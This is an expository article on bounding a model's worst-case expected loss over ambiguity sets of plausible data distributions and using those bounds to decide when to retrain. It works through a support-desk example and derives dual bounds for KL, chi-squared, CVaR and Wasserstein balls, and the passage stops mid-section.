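# Worst-case expected loss over sets of plausible data distributions, and when it justifies retraining a model

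## Expected loss when the data distribution is uncertain

A predictive model is trained on past data and then used on new data. Its builders usually judge it by its average error, which depends on the data as well as the model. A fraud detector, for example, can do well one year and badly the next because the customers changed. When nobody knows exactly how the new data are distributed, an analyst can't calculate a single figure for average error, but can often calculate an upper bound, which is the largest average error the model could have under any plausible data distribution. The mathematics of these bounds comes from statistical decision theory and from distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research. The bounds can help people decide whether to keep a model whose training data are old or pay for a new one.

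A small invented example illustrates most of the ideas, and readers can check its arithmetic by hand. A support desk passes some of its tickets to a specialist. Its model gives every ticket the same probability, q = 0.10, of needing a specialist, because one ticket in ten used to need one.

### Loss, expected loss and Bayes risk

A model, written f, is a rule that turns an input x (a medical image, the text of a ticket) into a prediction f(x). A loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number for how bad the prediction turned out to be, given the actual outcome y. A distribution P assigns probabilities to the pairs (x, y) that the model may meet. The expected loss is the average loss over those pairs:

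R(P, f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Statisticians also call this expected loss the risk. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes it from the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the examples a developer has. A low empirical risk on old data does not guarantee a low R(P, f) after P changes.

Even someone who knows P usually incurs some loss, because outcomes are partly random. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, write H(P) for the lowest expected loss that any choice can reach under P. They call it the Bayes loss or generalized entropy; it is also commonly called the Bayes risk. A model's excess loss, or regret, is R(P, f) − H(P), which is the only part of its expected loss that a better model could remove.

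The expected loss depends heavily on the loss function. Let y = 1 if a ticket needs a specialist and y = 0 otherwise, and suppose for now that the true share of tickets that need one is 0.30 while the model still predicts 0.10.

- **0-1 loss** is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the prediction has to become a yes or a no. A probability of 0.10 becomes "no", which is wrong for 30% of tickets, and the expected loss is 0.30. Answering "yes" would be wrong for 70%. The Bayes risk is therefore also 0.30 and the excess loss is zero.
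- **Brier loss** is the squared error (q − y)². Its expectation is 0.30 × 0.81 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.25. The best possible prediction, 0.30, has an expected loss of 0.21, which leaves an excess of 0.04.
- **Log loss** is −ln q when y = 1 and −ln(1 − q) when y = 0. Its expectation is about 0.76, the Bayes risk is about 0.61, and the excess is about 0.15.

A desk that only needs a yes or a no would gain nothing from correcting 0.10 to 0.30, but a desk that uses the probabilities, say to plan specialists' shifts, would benefit. Log loss also has no upper limit and is infinite when a model gives probability zero to something that then happens, whereas Brier loss in this form never exceeds 1. This difference matters a good deal when considering worst cases.

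Brier loss and log loss are proper losses, meaning that their expectation is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) associates each proper loss with an entropy, which is the Bayes risk, and a divergence between the true and the reported distribution, which is the excess loss. For log loss, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For Brier loss, as *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) notes, it is the squared difference between the two probabilities, here (0.10 − 0.30)² = 0.04. Grünwald and Dawid use a different convention, summing the squared error over both outcomes, which doubles every Brier figure above.

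### How deployment data come to differ

The probability of a pair (x, y) can be written as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y), and the standard types of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome, P(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images differ in contrast and brightness, but the correct label for a pedestrian is unchanged.

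Label shift is a change in how common the outcomes are, P(y), while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(x | y), stays fixed. The example in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) is an outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but it causes the same symptoms as before. A patient with those symptoms is now more likely to be ill, so a classifier trained before the outbreak underestimates the probability of disease.

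Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, describes a retail model that learned to predict that a 20% price cut would multiply demand by 2.5. After a new competitor starts running frequent promotions, the same cut multiplies demand by only 1.6. Usage varies, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats concept shift, conditional shift and concept drift as names for the same thing.

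Real data often combine types of shift. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) classified eight business-data tasks and found both covariate and concept shift in four, with covariate shift dominant in the other four. It also notes that accuracy can rise under shift if the new data contain more of the common classes, so detecting a shift is weak evidence that loss has risen. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of pure covariate shift and pure label shift to their intuitive appeal and ease of computation, and reports the criticism that neither is enough for common tasks.

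The ticket model makes a constant prediction that ignores the ticket's text, so its expected loss depends only on the overall share of specialist tickets. That share might have risen because a complicated product now sells better, or because ordinary staff lost access to a repair tool. The cause doesn't affect this model's loss, but it could determine whether a model that uses the text needs correction. Under pure covariate shift, where only the mix of tickets changes, a model that already had P(y | x) right for every kind of ticket would need none.

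A useful upper bound on expected loss requires some restriction on how the distribution can shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of classifying pictures of cats and dogs. If every label flips while the pictures stay the same, the unlabelled data look exactly as they did before, but a previously perfect classifier is now wrong every time.

### The ambiguity set and the worst case

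Analysts usually state the restriction as an ambiguity set U, which contains the distributions they consider plausible. They can specify U in several ways, for instance by limiting certain averages or by setting a maximum distance from a reference distribution. For the tickets, U is a range of shares.

Worst-case loss of f on U = sup { R(P, f) : P in U }

Minimax risk of U = inf over f of sup { R(P, f) : P in U }

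"Sup" is the maximum, or the least upper bound if no distribution attains a maximum, and "inf" is the minimum, or the greatest lower bound if no model attains a minimum. The worst-case loss is defined for one fixed model, while the minimax risk is the smallest worst-case loss that any model could reach, so it measures how hard U itself is.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place this approach between two others. Stochastic programming assumes a single distribution and minimizes the average loss under it. Robust optimization ignores probabilities and minimizes the loss under the worst single outcome. In the ticket example, assuming a share of 0.30 gives the current model an expected Brier loss of 0.25. Considering only the worst outcome gives 0.81, the loss on any ticket that needs a specialist, however rare such tickets are. If the share may be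 anything from 0.20 to 0.40, the worst-case expected loss is 0.33. Unlike 0.81, this figure depends on what the desk knows about the share. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

### Wald's criterion and the alternative of averaging

Abraham Wald brought the worst-case criterion into statistics before Scarf's paper. According to a biography at the University of St Andrews, Wald's first paper on the decision problem already contained the principle of minimizing the maximum risk, and there is disagreement over how much the principle owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. Wald later named the principle in the title of a 1945 paper, *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*.

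*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) assumes the statistician knows only that the true distribution belongs to some class. It defines risk as the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of making observations. A decision about retraining also requires adding the cost of information to the loss from error.

Wald then sets out two ways to choose. A Bayes solution minimizes the average risk under a prior, which is a probability distribution over the candidate distributions. A minimax solution minimizes the largest risk over those candidates. Wald says only that minimax seems "a reasonable solution" when no prior exists or when the experimenter does not know the prior. Under general conditions, a minimax solution is also the Bayes solution for a least favourable prior, meaning one that makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible.

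A manager who thinks all shares between 0.20 and 0.40 are equally likely would put the current model's average loss on the tickets at 0.25. A colleague who is fairly sure the share is near 0.20 would put it close to 0.17. The worst case is 0.33 for both, since calculating it requires no view about which shares are likelier. That is its attraction but also its weakness, because the figure stays at 0.33 even when there is good evidence that a share of 0.40 is very unlikely.

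Decision theory doesn't settle how to choose an action when the data distribution is uncertain. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) starts from the near-universal advice to discard any action if another does at least as well under every plausible distribution and better under at least one. Manski finds no clearly best way to choose among the remaining actions, and discusses averaging the loss across distributions, minimizing the worst-case loss, and minimax regret, which minimizes the largest excess loss. Kuhn and colleagues cite evidence that people dislike unknown odds. For example, many would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix. This evidence doesn't establish whether the preference is wise.

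The shortage of evidence is a better reason to look at worst cases here. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, observe that teams deciding whether to retrain usually have only a few examples and do not know what kind of shift they face or how large it is. Such data may support only a range for the expected loss.

### Retraining and what it costs

Retraining means replacing the current model with one fitted to newer information. Regol and colleagues allow any retraining method, including fine-tuning the old model or training a new one from scratch. For the ticket desk, retraining means changing one number.

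Retraining has costs beyond computing, although the computing bill can itself be large. *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (2025) includes the search for good training settings, cross-validation and repeated rounds of evaluation in that bill. Regol and colleagues add energy, data collection and cleaning, the experts who deploy and maintain the model, and the risk that comes with any new deployment. In *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026), Katz also lists validation, governance and disruption to users. Katz's other article gives an illustrative total of around $1,000, based on four engineer-hours at $150 an hour plus a premium for deployment risk. A large model could cost far more. At the ticket desk, computing would be free, and nearly all the money would go on labelling recent tickets to estimate the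 new share and checking any other systems that read the model's output.

Keeping a model trained on old data also loses performance, a loss that *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) calls the staleness cost. Other possible responses include alerting a person and going back to an earlier version. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) assigns separate costs to these two responses and to retraining.

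### The ticket desk's decision

Now let the share of tickets that need a specialist be θ. It used to be 0.10. All the desk knows today is that θ lies somewhere between 0.20 and 0.40. With Brier loss, a constant prediction q has an expected loss of

θ(1 − q)² + (1 − θ)q² = q² + (1 − 2q)θ

The current model has q = 0.10, so its expected loss is 0.01 + 0.8θ. The Bayes risk among models that use no information about the ticket is θ(1 − θ), so the current model's excess loss is (0.10 − θ)².

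| Share θ | Current model's expected loss | Bayes risk | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (old share) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The expected loss has risen from 0.09 to between 0.17 and 0.33, depending on θ. Most of that rise would remain even with the best possible constant, although a team watching only the expected loss would probably want a new model at once. The best constant would reduce the loss by only 0.01 per ticket if θ is 0.20, even though the loss has almost doubled, and by 0.09 if θ is 0.40.

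The gain from replacing the model is the current model's expected loss minus the retrained model's under the same θ. To justify retraining, this gain, totaled over all the tickets the new model will handle and measured in the same units as the cost, must exceed what the desk spends on retraining. The desk must decide without knowing θ, and a new model with a lower worst-case loss could still have a higher expected loss than the old one at the true share θ.

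## Which distributions count as plausible

The ticket desk could describe its ambiguity set with two numbers, 0.20 and 0.40, because its model's loss depends only on the share of specialist tickets. Most models use many inputs, and their data can change in far more ways, so the analyst needs a rule for which distributions belong to U. That choice determines where the problem falls between stochastic programming and robust optimization, as Rahimian and Mehrotra point out in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022). In *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric* (2017), Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn ask for a set large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, but small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would make decisions too cautious.

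Many definitions start from a reference distribution P₀, such as a sample of recent data, and admit every distribution within some radius of it, a set called a ball. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats Wasserstein and divergence balls as the standard examples. The choice of distance matters as much as the radius, because each distance suits a different kind of change. For the tickets, let P₀ have a specialist share of 0.30, the middle of the desk's range.

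### Contamination and total variation

Contamination means that a fraction ε of new cases comes from an unknown source C, while the rest still follow the reference distribution:

U = { (1 − ε)P₀ + εC : C is any distribution }

This model, due to the statistician Peter Huber, fits a burst of spam or a new customer whose tickets are unlike any the desk has received. Because C can be anything, the set also includes implausible sources. *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity* (2026) addresses this by requiring C to lie in a Wasserstein ball (defined below).

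The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Kuhn and colleagues show that it also equals the smallest fraction of cases that must change to turn one distribution into the other. A total variation ball of radius r therefore allows any change to at most a fraction r of cases.

Every distribution with contamination ε lies in the total variation ball of radius ε, but the ball also contains other distributions. With ε = 0.10, contamination allows the share of specialist tickets to range from 0.27 to 0.37, while total variation allows 0.20 to 0.40. Contamination replaces a tenth of every kind of ticket, whereas total variation allows all ten percentage points to come from specialist tickets.

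### Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared balls

Total variation ignores how common a case used to be. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-squared divergences take this into account. For distributions on a finite list of cases z,

KL(P, P₀) = Σ P(z) ln[P(z)/P₀(z)]

χ²(P, P₀) = Σ [P(z) − P₀(z)]²/P₀(z)

If one type of ticket grows from 1% of the total to 10%, the total variation distance is 0.09, the same as for growth from 50% to 59%. The KL divergence is about 0.144 for the rare type and 0.016 for the common one, and the chi-squared divergence is about 0.82 for the rare type and 0.03 for the common one. KL and chi-squared balls therefore suit a changing mix of familiar cases in which a tenfold jump would be a surprise, but they are a poor choice if rare cases are the ones likely to surge.

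A more basic limitation is that both divergences are infinite if P gives positive probability to something that has probability zero under P₀. So when P₀ is a sample, every distribution in the ball is a reweighting of the sampled points. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that, for continuous data, a KL ball around the sample contains the true distribution with probability 0. Ticket text isn't continuous, but nearly every new ticket is worded differently from the old ones, so the problem is much the same.

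Swapping the arguments to KL(P₀, P) lets the ball include distributions that put probability on new points, but each must still give positive probability to every sampled point, which no continuous distribution does. An analyst can instead sort cases into a few types or replace the sample with a smooth fitted distribution.

A bound can still be valid when the set does not contain the true distribution. Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Lam on the swapped version. If the set's radius shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size, then for large samples the worst-case loss becomes the least conservative upper confidence bound on the true expected loss. This result concerns sampling error and assumes that the sample comes from the distribution of interest, so it offers no protection if new kinds of case arrive later.

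### Subgroups above a minimum size

Another option is to cap how much more likely any event can become:

P(A) ≤ P₀(A)/α for every event A

This is equivalent to P₀ = αP + (1 − α)P′ for some distribution P′, so P describes a subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the reference population. Under contamination, the reference population is instead part of the new one.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) use sets of this kind in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* to protect groups that the data doesn't identify. For example, US lenders generally can't ask loan applicants for their race, so they can't calculate the loss for each racial group, but they can still bound the loss for every group above a given size.

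The cap can allow large shifts. If the ticket desk uses its old data as the reference, where the share of tickets needing a specialist is 0.10, and sets α = 0.25, the share can fall to zero or rise to 0.40, because a quarter of the old tickets could include none or all of those that needed a specialist. But the set can miss tickets about a product launched last month, however small α is, because they are not a subgroup of the old tickets.

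### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance measures how far cases have to move. Imagine P₀ as a pile of sand that someone has to reshape into P, at a cost that depends on how far each grain travels. With d(z, z₀) as the distance between two cases,

W_p(P, P₀) = [inf E d(Z, Z₀)^p]^(1/p)

where Z follows P, Z₀ follows P₀, and the infimum covers all ways of pairing them. A Wasserstein ball fits changes that nudge many cases slightly, such as a camera that drifts out of calibration. It can contain points outside the sample, and continuous distributions as well as discrete ones.

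The exponent p determines how strictly the ball limits large moves. With p = 1 and a radius of 0.10, 1% of cases may move 10 units if the rest stay put. As p grows, long moves count more heavily, and at p = ∞ only the longest move counts. No case can then move farther than the radius, though all of them may move that far. Kuhn and colleagues link this version to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

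Which distributions fall within the ball depends on d, which the data rarely determine. If a ticket that needs a specialist is one unit away from a ticket that doesn't, a radius of 0.10 with p = 1 allows the share of specialist tickets to range from 0.20 to 0.40. If the analyst sets that distance to two units, the range shrinks to between 0.25 and 0.35. Choosing d is even harder for text. A distance that counts changed words puts "won't start" far from "fails to boot" and close to "will start", so the ball would include reversals of meaning and leave out harmless paraphrases.

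### Known averages and known groups

A moment set contains every distribution whose averages satisfy given limits:

U = { P : E_P[g(Z)] lies in F }

Here g lists the features to average, and F is the set of values allowed for those averages. The ticket desk's U has this form, with g equal to the outcome y and F the interval from 0.20 to 0.40. Moment sets are a natural choice when a firm has summary figures but no individual records.

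The average determines the whole distribution of a yes-or-no outcome, but for other quantities, many different distributions can have the same average. Suppose the desk knows only that tickets average 100 words. Markov's inequality implies that at most 10% of them can have 1,000 words or more, and no smaller bound is correct. But the share reaches 10% only if nine tickets in ten are empty and the rest have exactly 1,000 words. Kuhn and colleagues suggest excluding such distributions by also requiring a plausible shape, such as a single peak. Limiting more averages helps too, but calculating the worst case is generally intractable once the limits involve third or higher powers of the data.

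If the analyst knows the distributions P₁, …, P_k of several groups but not their future proportions, U can contain all their mixtures:

U = { λ₁P₁ + … + λ_kP_k : each λ_i ≥ 0, and they sum to 1 }

*Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that the worst mixture for a given decision is always one of the listed distributions. Suppose 20% of tickets about product A and 40% of those about product B need a specialist. The share in any mixture of the two is then between 20% and 40%. If a new product C makes up half of all tickets and 60% of those need a specialist, while the share for A and B together stays at 30%, the overall share is 45%, which no mixture of A and B can produce.

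For the ticket model, each of these sets reduces to a range of shares. The table gives the smallest setting at which each range reaches 0.40. Ranges that use a reference share are centred on 0.30.

| Ambiguity set | Setting | Shares allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | ε = 1/7 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| Total variation ball | radius 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| KL ball | radius 0.0226 | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| Chi-squared ball | radius 0.0476 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
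| Density-ratio cap | α = 0.75 | 0.07 to 0.40 |
| Wasserstein ball, p = 1, labels one unit apart | radius 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Known average | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Mixtures of products A and B | any weights | 0.20 to 0.40 |

The current model's worst-case Brier loss is 0.33 on every one of these sets, because its loss rises with the share. The lower ends of the sets still matter for retraining, because at a share of 0.07 the current prediction of 0.10 is nearly right, and changing it to 0.30 would raise the expected loss from about 0.07 to 0.12.

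### Joint and marginal sets

In a joint set, the whole distribution of pairs (x, y) can vary, including P(y | x), the distribution of labels for a given input. In a marginal set, only the distribution of inputs can vary and P(y | x) stays fixed, so the set describes pure covariate shift. The choice can change the bound substantially, even with the same minimum subgroup size.

Duchi and colleagues study the marginal form of the subgroup set, which they describe as mixture covariate shifts. The input distribution satisfies P₀(x) = αQ(x) + (1 − α)Q′(x), and U contains every Q whose share α is at least some minimum α₀. The "latent covariate mixtures" of their title are these hidden groups of inputs, one of which could be tickets about printers. The joint form also includes groups selected by outcome, such as the printer tickets the model happened to get wrong. Nobody could recognize that group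 in advance, and its high loss may be mostly bad luck. The joint worst case is never lower than the marginal one, and is generally higher unless the input fully determines the label.

Their one-dimensional regression shows how wide the gap can be. Each input has a 15% chance of falling between −1 and 0, and otherwise falls between 0 and 1. The label is |x|, with standard normal noise added only for positive inputs. The model is a straight line through the origin, and its loss is the absolute error. A line with slope 1 fits the positive inputs as well as any line can, and its expected loss of about 0.80 on them is all due to noise. On the negative inputs it slopes the wrong way and has an expected loss of 1. Minimizing the average loss tends to produce a line that fits this smaller group poorly.

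Duchi and colleagues find that the joint set doesn't fix this. Its worst case depends on the pairs with the highest observed loss, which are mostly noisy points on the right, so the upper bound is loose and the resulting line still doesn't fit both sides well. The worst case over the marginal set depends on the inputs with a high expected loss, which averages out the noise and gives a bound close to the true worst case over groups of inputs. For the line with slope 1, a calculation from their set-up (the figures are not in their article) gives an average loss of about 1.89 over the worst 15% of pairs, three quarters of which are on the right, and a marginal worst case of about 1.16.

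A marginal bound is safe only if P(y | x) stays fixed. Duchi and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when human annotators assign labels by looking at x. They doubt it holds when predicting whether offenders will reoffend, where x might be the type of crime and the subgroups might be racial groups. Income and location also affect the outcome, and if nobody measures them, P(y | x) is likely to differ between groups. They extend their method to allow a limited amount of this confounding. The ticket desk faces the same problem if ordinary staff lose access to a repair tool, because identical tickets will then need specialists more often.

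A set of plausible distributions can also let inputs and labels change in specified ways. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) lists several plausible input distributions and several plausible labelling rules, pairs every input distribution with every rule, and includes all mixtures of the results. If two of these pairs share a labelling rule, their total variation distance is the distance between their input distributions. If they share an input distribution, it is the average disagreement between their labelling rules over that distribution.

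When both change, the effects interact. Suppose that losing the repair tool sends an extra 40% of hardware tickets to specialists. The overall share sent to specialists rises by 4 percentage points if hardware makes up a tenth of all tickets, and by 20 points if it makes up half. A team that measured the effect in a month with few hardware tickets would badly underestimate it for a month with many. This approach requires no radius, but it can miss a new environment that isn't on the lists, just as a mixture of known groups can miss a new group.

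### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, usually convex, that represents uncertainty when the evidence doesn't support a single distribution. Venkatesh and colleagues take the word "credal" from the theory of imprecise probability, which studies how to reason under such uncertainty. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) traces credal sets to work by Levi in 1978 and Walley in 1991. *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022) notes that linear constraints on the probabilities produce closed and convex sets, which linear programming can handle efficiently.

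Credal sets overlap heavily with ambiguity sets. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes distributionally robust optimization as learning against the worst case over a credal set. Some of the sets above also have names in the older theory. *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2019) studies a family of models, built from one reference probability, that generalizes both contamination and the pari-mutuel model. The pari-mutuel model limits each event's probability to a fixed multiple of its reference probability, which is equivalent to the density-ratio cap.

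Researchers in this field often work with the lowest and highest expectations of a quantity over the set, called its lower and upper previsions. The worst-case expected loss is the upper prevision of the loss. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* states that working with coherent lower previsions is equivalent to working with closed convex sets of distributions. The paper also describes a "sensitivity analysis" interpretation, in which one ideal distribution exists and the set reflects uncertainty about which one it is. Bounds on a deployed model's loss need something close to this interpretation, because they are limits on the average loss under whichever distribution turns out to be true.

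In machine learning, "credal set" often refers more narrowly to a set of predicted distributions for one input. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* observes that existing methods derive such sets from disagreement among models trained on the same data. That disagreement is a poor guide to deployment shift, because ten models trained on last year's tickets may agree perfectly about a new ticket and all be out of date.

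### Why convexity matters

A set U is convex if, whenever it contains P and Q, it also contains every mixture tP + (1 − t)Q with t between 0 and 1. Reasonable knowledge can produce a set that is not convex. If the desk knew only that the variance of the yes-or-no outcome was 0.16, the share θ would have to be 0.20 or 0.80, the only solutions of θ(1 − θ) = 0.16. The equal mixture of those two distributions has a share of 0.50, which would be ruled out.

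Under Brier loss, the Bayes risk is 0.16 for either possible share. But the lowest loss that a constant prediction can guarantee is 0.25, achieved by predicting 0.50. This equals the Bayes risk of an equal mixture of the two distributions, which has a share of 0.50. Results that equate the minimax risk with the largest Bayes risk in U therefore usually require U to be convex, so that it includes such mixtures.

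Corrections to a model also require U to be convex. A natural correction replaces the current prediction with its projection, the nearest member of U. Suppose the current prediction is 0.45 and U contains only the shares 0.20 and 0.80. The projection is 0.20, but if the true share is 0.80, changing the prediction to 0.20 raises the expected loss from about 0.28 to 0.52. If U instead contains every share from 0.20 to 0.80, then 0.45 is already a member and the projection doesn't change it.

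All the main sets defined above are convex, provided that F is convex for moment sets and the set of input distributions is convex for marginal sets. Contamination, density-ratio caps and moment sets impose linear conditions on P, and mixtures of known groups are convex by construction. For the balls, Kuhn and colleagues show that the divergences and transport costs are convex functions of the distributions, so a mixture of two members stays within the radius. For marginal sets, mixing two distributions with the same P(y | x) leaves P(y | x) unchanged.

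A family such as "all normal distributions with a mean between 0 and 10" is not convex, because a mixture of two normal distributions can have two peaks. The analyst can add the missing mixtures without raising a fixed model's worst-case loss, because the model's expected loss under a mixture is the weighted average of its expected losses under the components. The guaranteed gain from replacing one fixed model with another doesn't fall either, because the gain averages in the same way.

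## The worst-case loss of one fixed model

A ball around a reference distribution contains infinitely many distributions, but finding the worst-case loss of a fixed model usually reduces to choosing one or two numbers. Each case z = (x, y) has a fixed loss L(z) = ℓ(f(x), y), and changing the distribution P changes only how often each loss occurs. The expected loss is therefore linear in P, and the problem of maximizing it over a convex set has a dual, which is a smaller minimization problem. Every feasible choice in the dual gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and under mild conditions the lowest of these bounds equals that loss.

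We can compare the sets using a hypothetical classifier that gets 10% of cases wrong under P₀. With 0-1 loss, its expected loss is its error rate.

### Deriving the Kullback–Leibler bound

Let U contain every P with KL(P, P₀) ≤ r. Choose any number λ > 0, multiply the probability of each case by e^(L(z)/λ), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

P_λ(z) = P₀(z) e^(L(z)/λ) / M(λ), where M(λ) = E_P₀[e^(L/λ)]

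This "tilted" distribution makes costly cases more common, and a smaller λ tilts it further. For any P in the ball, the definition of the divergence gives

KL(P, P_λ) = KL(P, P₀) − E_P[L]/λ + ln M(λ)

The left side is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. Rearranging gives

E_P[L] ≤ λ KL(P, P₀) + λ ln M(λ) ≤ λr + λ ln M(λ)

The last expression doesn't depend on P, so it bounds the expected loss for the whole ball, whatever the value of λ. The best bound is the lowest:

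Worst-case loss = inf over λ > 0 of { λr + λ ln E_P₀[e^(L/λ)] }

This bound is exact. If we choose λ so that KL(P_λ, P₀) = r, then P_λ belongs to the ball and both inequalities hold with equality at P = P_λ, so the tilted distribution is the worst case. If the radius is too large for any λ to satisfy this, the worst case puts all the probability on the cases with the highest loss. For the classifier, this happens at a radius of about 2.3.

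Kuhn and colleagues derive the same formula using two Lagrange multipliers, one for the radius and one for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. They solve for the second in closed form, which leaves only λ.

For the classifier, M(λ) = 0.9 + 0.1e^(1/λ). At a radius of 0.05, λ = 2 gives a bound of 22.6% and λ = 1 gives 20.9%. The minimum is 20.7%, near λ = 1.17, so the bound at λ = 1 is valid but slightly loose. The worst-case distribution makes each error about 2.07 times as likely as before and each correct answer about 0.88 times as likely.

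When the loss is a linear function of normally distributed data, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case loss is the mean loss plus √(2r) times the loss's standard deviation. The worst distribution is also normal, with the same covariances and a shifted mean. Some losses have tails so heavy that E_P₀[e^(L/λ)] is infinite for every λ, and their worst-case loss is infinite at any positive radius. A calculation on a sample won't reveal this, because a sample of finite losses always gives a finite answer.

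### Contamination, total variation and chi-squared

Under contamination, the worst source consists entirely of cases with the highest possible loss:

Worst-case loss = (1 − ε) E_P₀[L] + ε sup L

With ε = 0.05, the classifier's worst-case error is 14.5%.

In a total variation ball, the worst distribution takes the fraction r of cases with the lowest losses and moves them to the highest loss:

Worst-case loss = r sup L + (1 − r) × (mean of the worst 1 − r of losses)

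At a radius of 0.05, 5% of the cases change from correct to wrong, which raises the error rate from 10% to 15%. Contamination gives a slightly lower error rate because the new cases also replace some of the old errors.

Both formulas use the highest loss over all possible cases, including those that have never occurred. With log loss, both bounds are infinite, however small the radius, if the model can assign probabilities arbitrarily close to zero to outcomes that could happen. Kuhn and colleagues also describe a restricted total variation ball that admits only cases possible under P₀. Its worst-case loss can be lower, but if P₀ is a sample, a single outlier sets the maximum loss.

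For the chi-squared ball, write P(z)/P₀(z) = 1 + h(z). Then h has mean zero under P₀, and the divergence is E_P₀[h²]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_P[L] = E_P₀[L] + E_P₀[h(L − E_P₀[L])] ≤ E_P₀[L] + √(r Var_P₀(L))

The two sides are equal when h is proportional to each loss minus the average loss. The classifier's losses have a variance of 0.09, so a radius of 0.05 adds √0.0045, or about 6.7 percentage points, for a total of 16.7%.

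At large radii, the same recipe could give the cheapest cases negative probabilities. The bound is then valid but too high. With (a)₊ for the larger of a and zero, the exact value is

inf over η of { η + √(1 + r) √E_P₀[(L − η)₊²] }

and the worst distribution gives no probability to cases whose loss is below the best η.

### Density-ratio caps and CVaR

If no event can become more than 1/α times as likely, the worst distribution gives the costliest fraction α of cases as much probability as the cap allows and gives the rest none. The worst-case loss is the mean of the worst fraction α of losses, which finance calls the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. For any number η,

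E_P[L] ≤ η + E_P[(L − η)₊] ≤ η + (1/α) E_P₀[(L − η)₊]

Minimizing the last expression over η gives the CVaR, and the best η is the loss that separates the worst fraction α of cases from the rest. With a cap of 2, α is one half. All the classifier's errors fit into the worst half of cases, so its worst-case error is 20%.

Papers label CVaR levels differently. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) calls the mean of the worst 5% of losses the CVaR at level 0.05, while *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) calls it the CVaR at level 0.95.

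Li and colleagues also reverse the calculation for users who find it hard to choose α. The user sets the highest acceptable loss and finds the smallest subgroup size at which the worst-case loss stays within that limit. For the classifier, with a limit of 25%, that size is 40% of the population. A smaller size would mean that the model's loss is also acceptable for smaller subgroups.

These calculations use joint sets, whose distributions can put extra weight on exactly the examples the model gets wrong. For a marginal set, the same formulas apply with L replaced by μ(x), the expected loss given the input. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of every kind of input, no change in the mix of inputs can raise its error rate. If all the errors come from a fifth of the inputs, on which it is wrong half the time, a cap of 2 again gives a worst-case error rate of 20%.

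### Wasserstein balls

The Lipschitz constant of the loss, Lip(L), is the steepest rate at which the loss changes with distance. If a case moves from Z₀ to Z, its loss rises by at most Lip(L) × d(Z, Z₀). Averaging over the cheapest way of turning P₀ into P gives, for p = 1,

E_P[L] ≤ E_P₀[L] + r Lip(L)

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) derives this inequality from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which states that the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their expectations of the same function, over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most one. The 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues proves that the worst-case loss equals the right-hand side if the loss is convex and Lipschitz and cases can lie anywhere in the space.

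Usually no distribution attains this maximum, but a sequence of distributions approaches it by moving an ever smaller fraction q of the probability a distance r/q in the steepest direction. With a radius r of 0.05, for example, one case in a thousand could move 50 units. If real cases can't lie that far away, the bound may be too high. It can also be too high if the loss isn't convex. If the loss is capped at 1, for example, the expected loss can't exceed 1, however steep the loss is below the cap.

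A more general dual takes the shape of the loss and the space into account:

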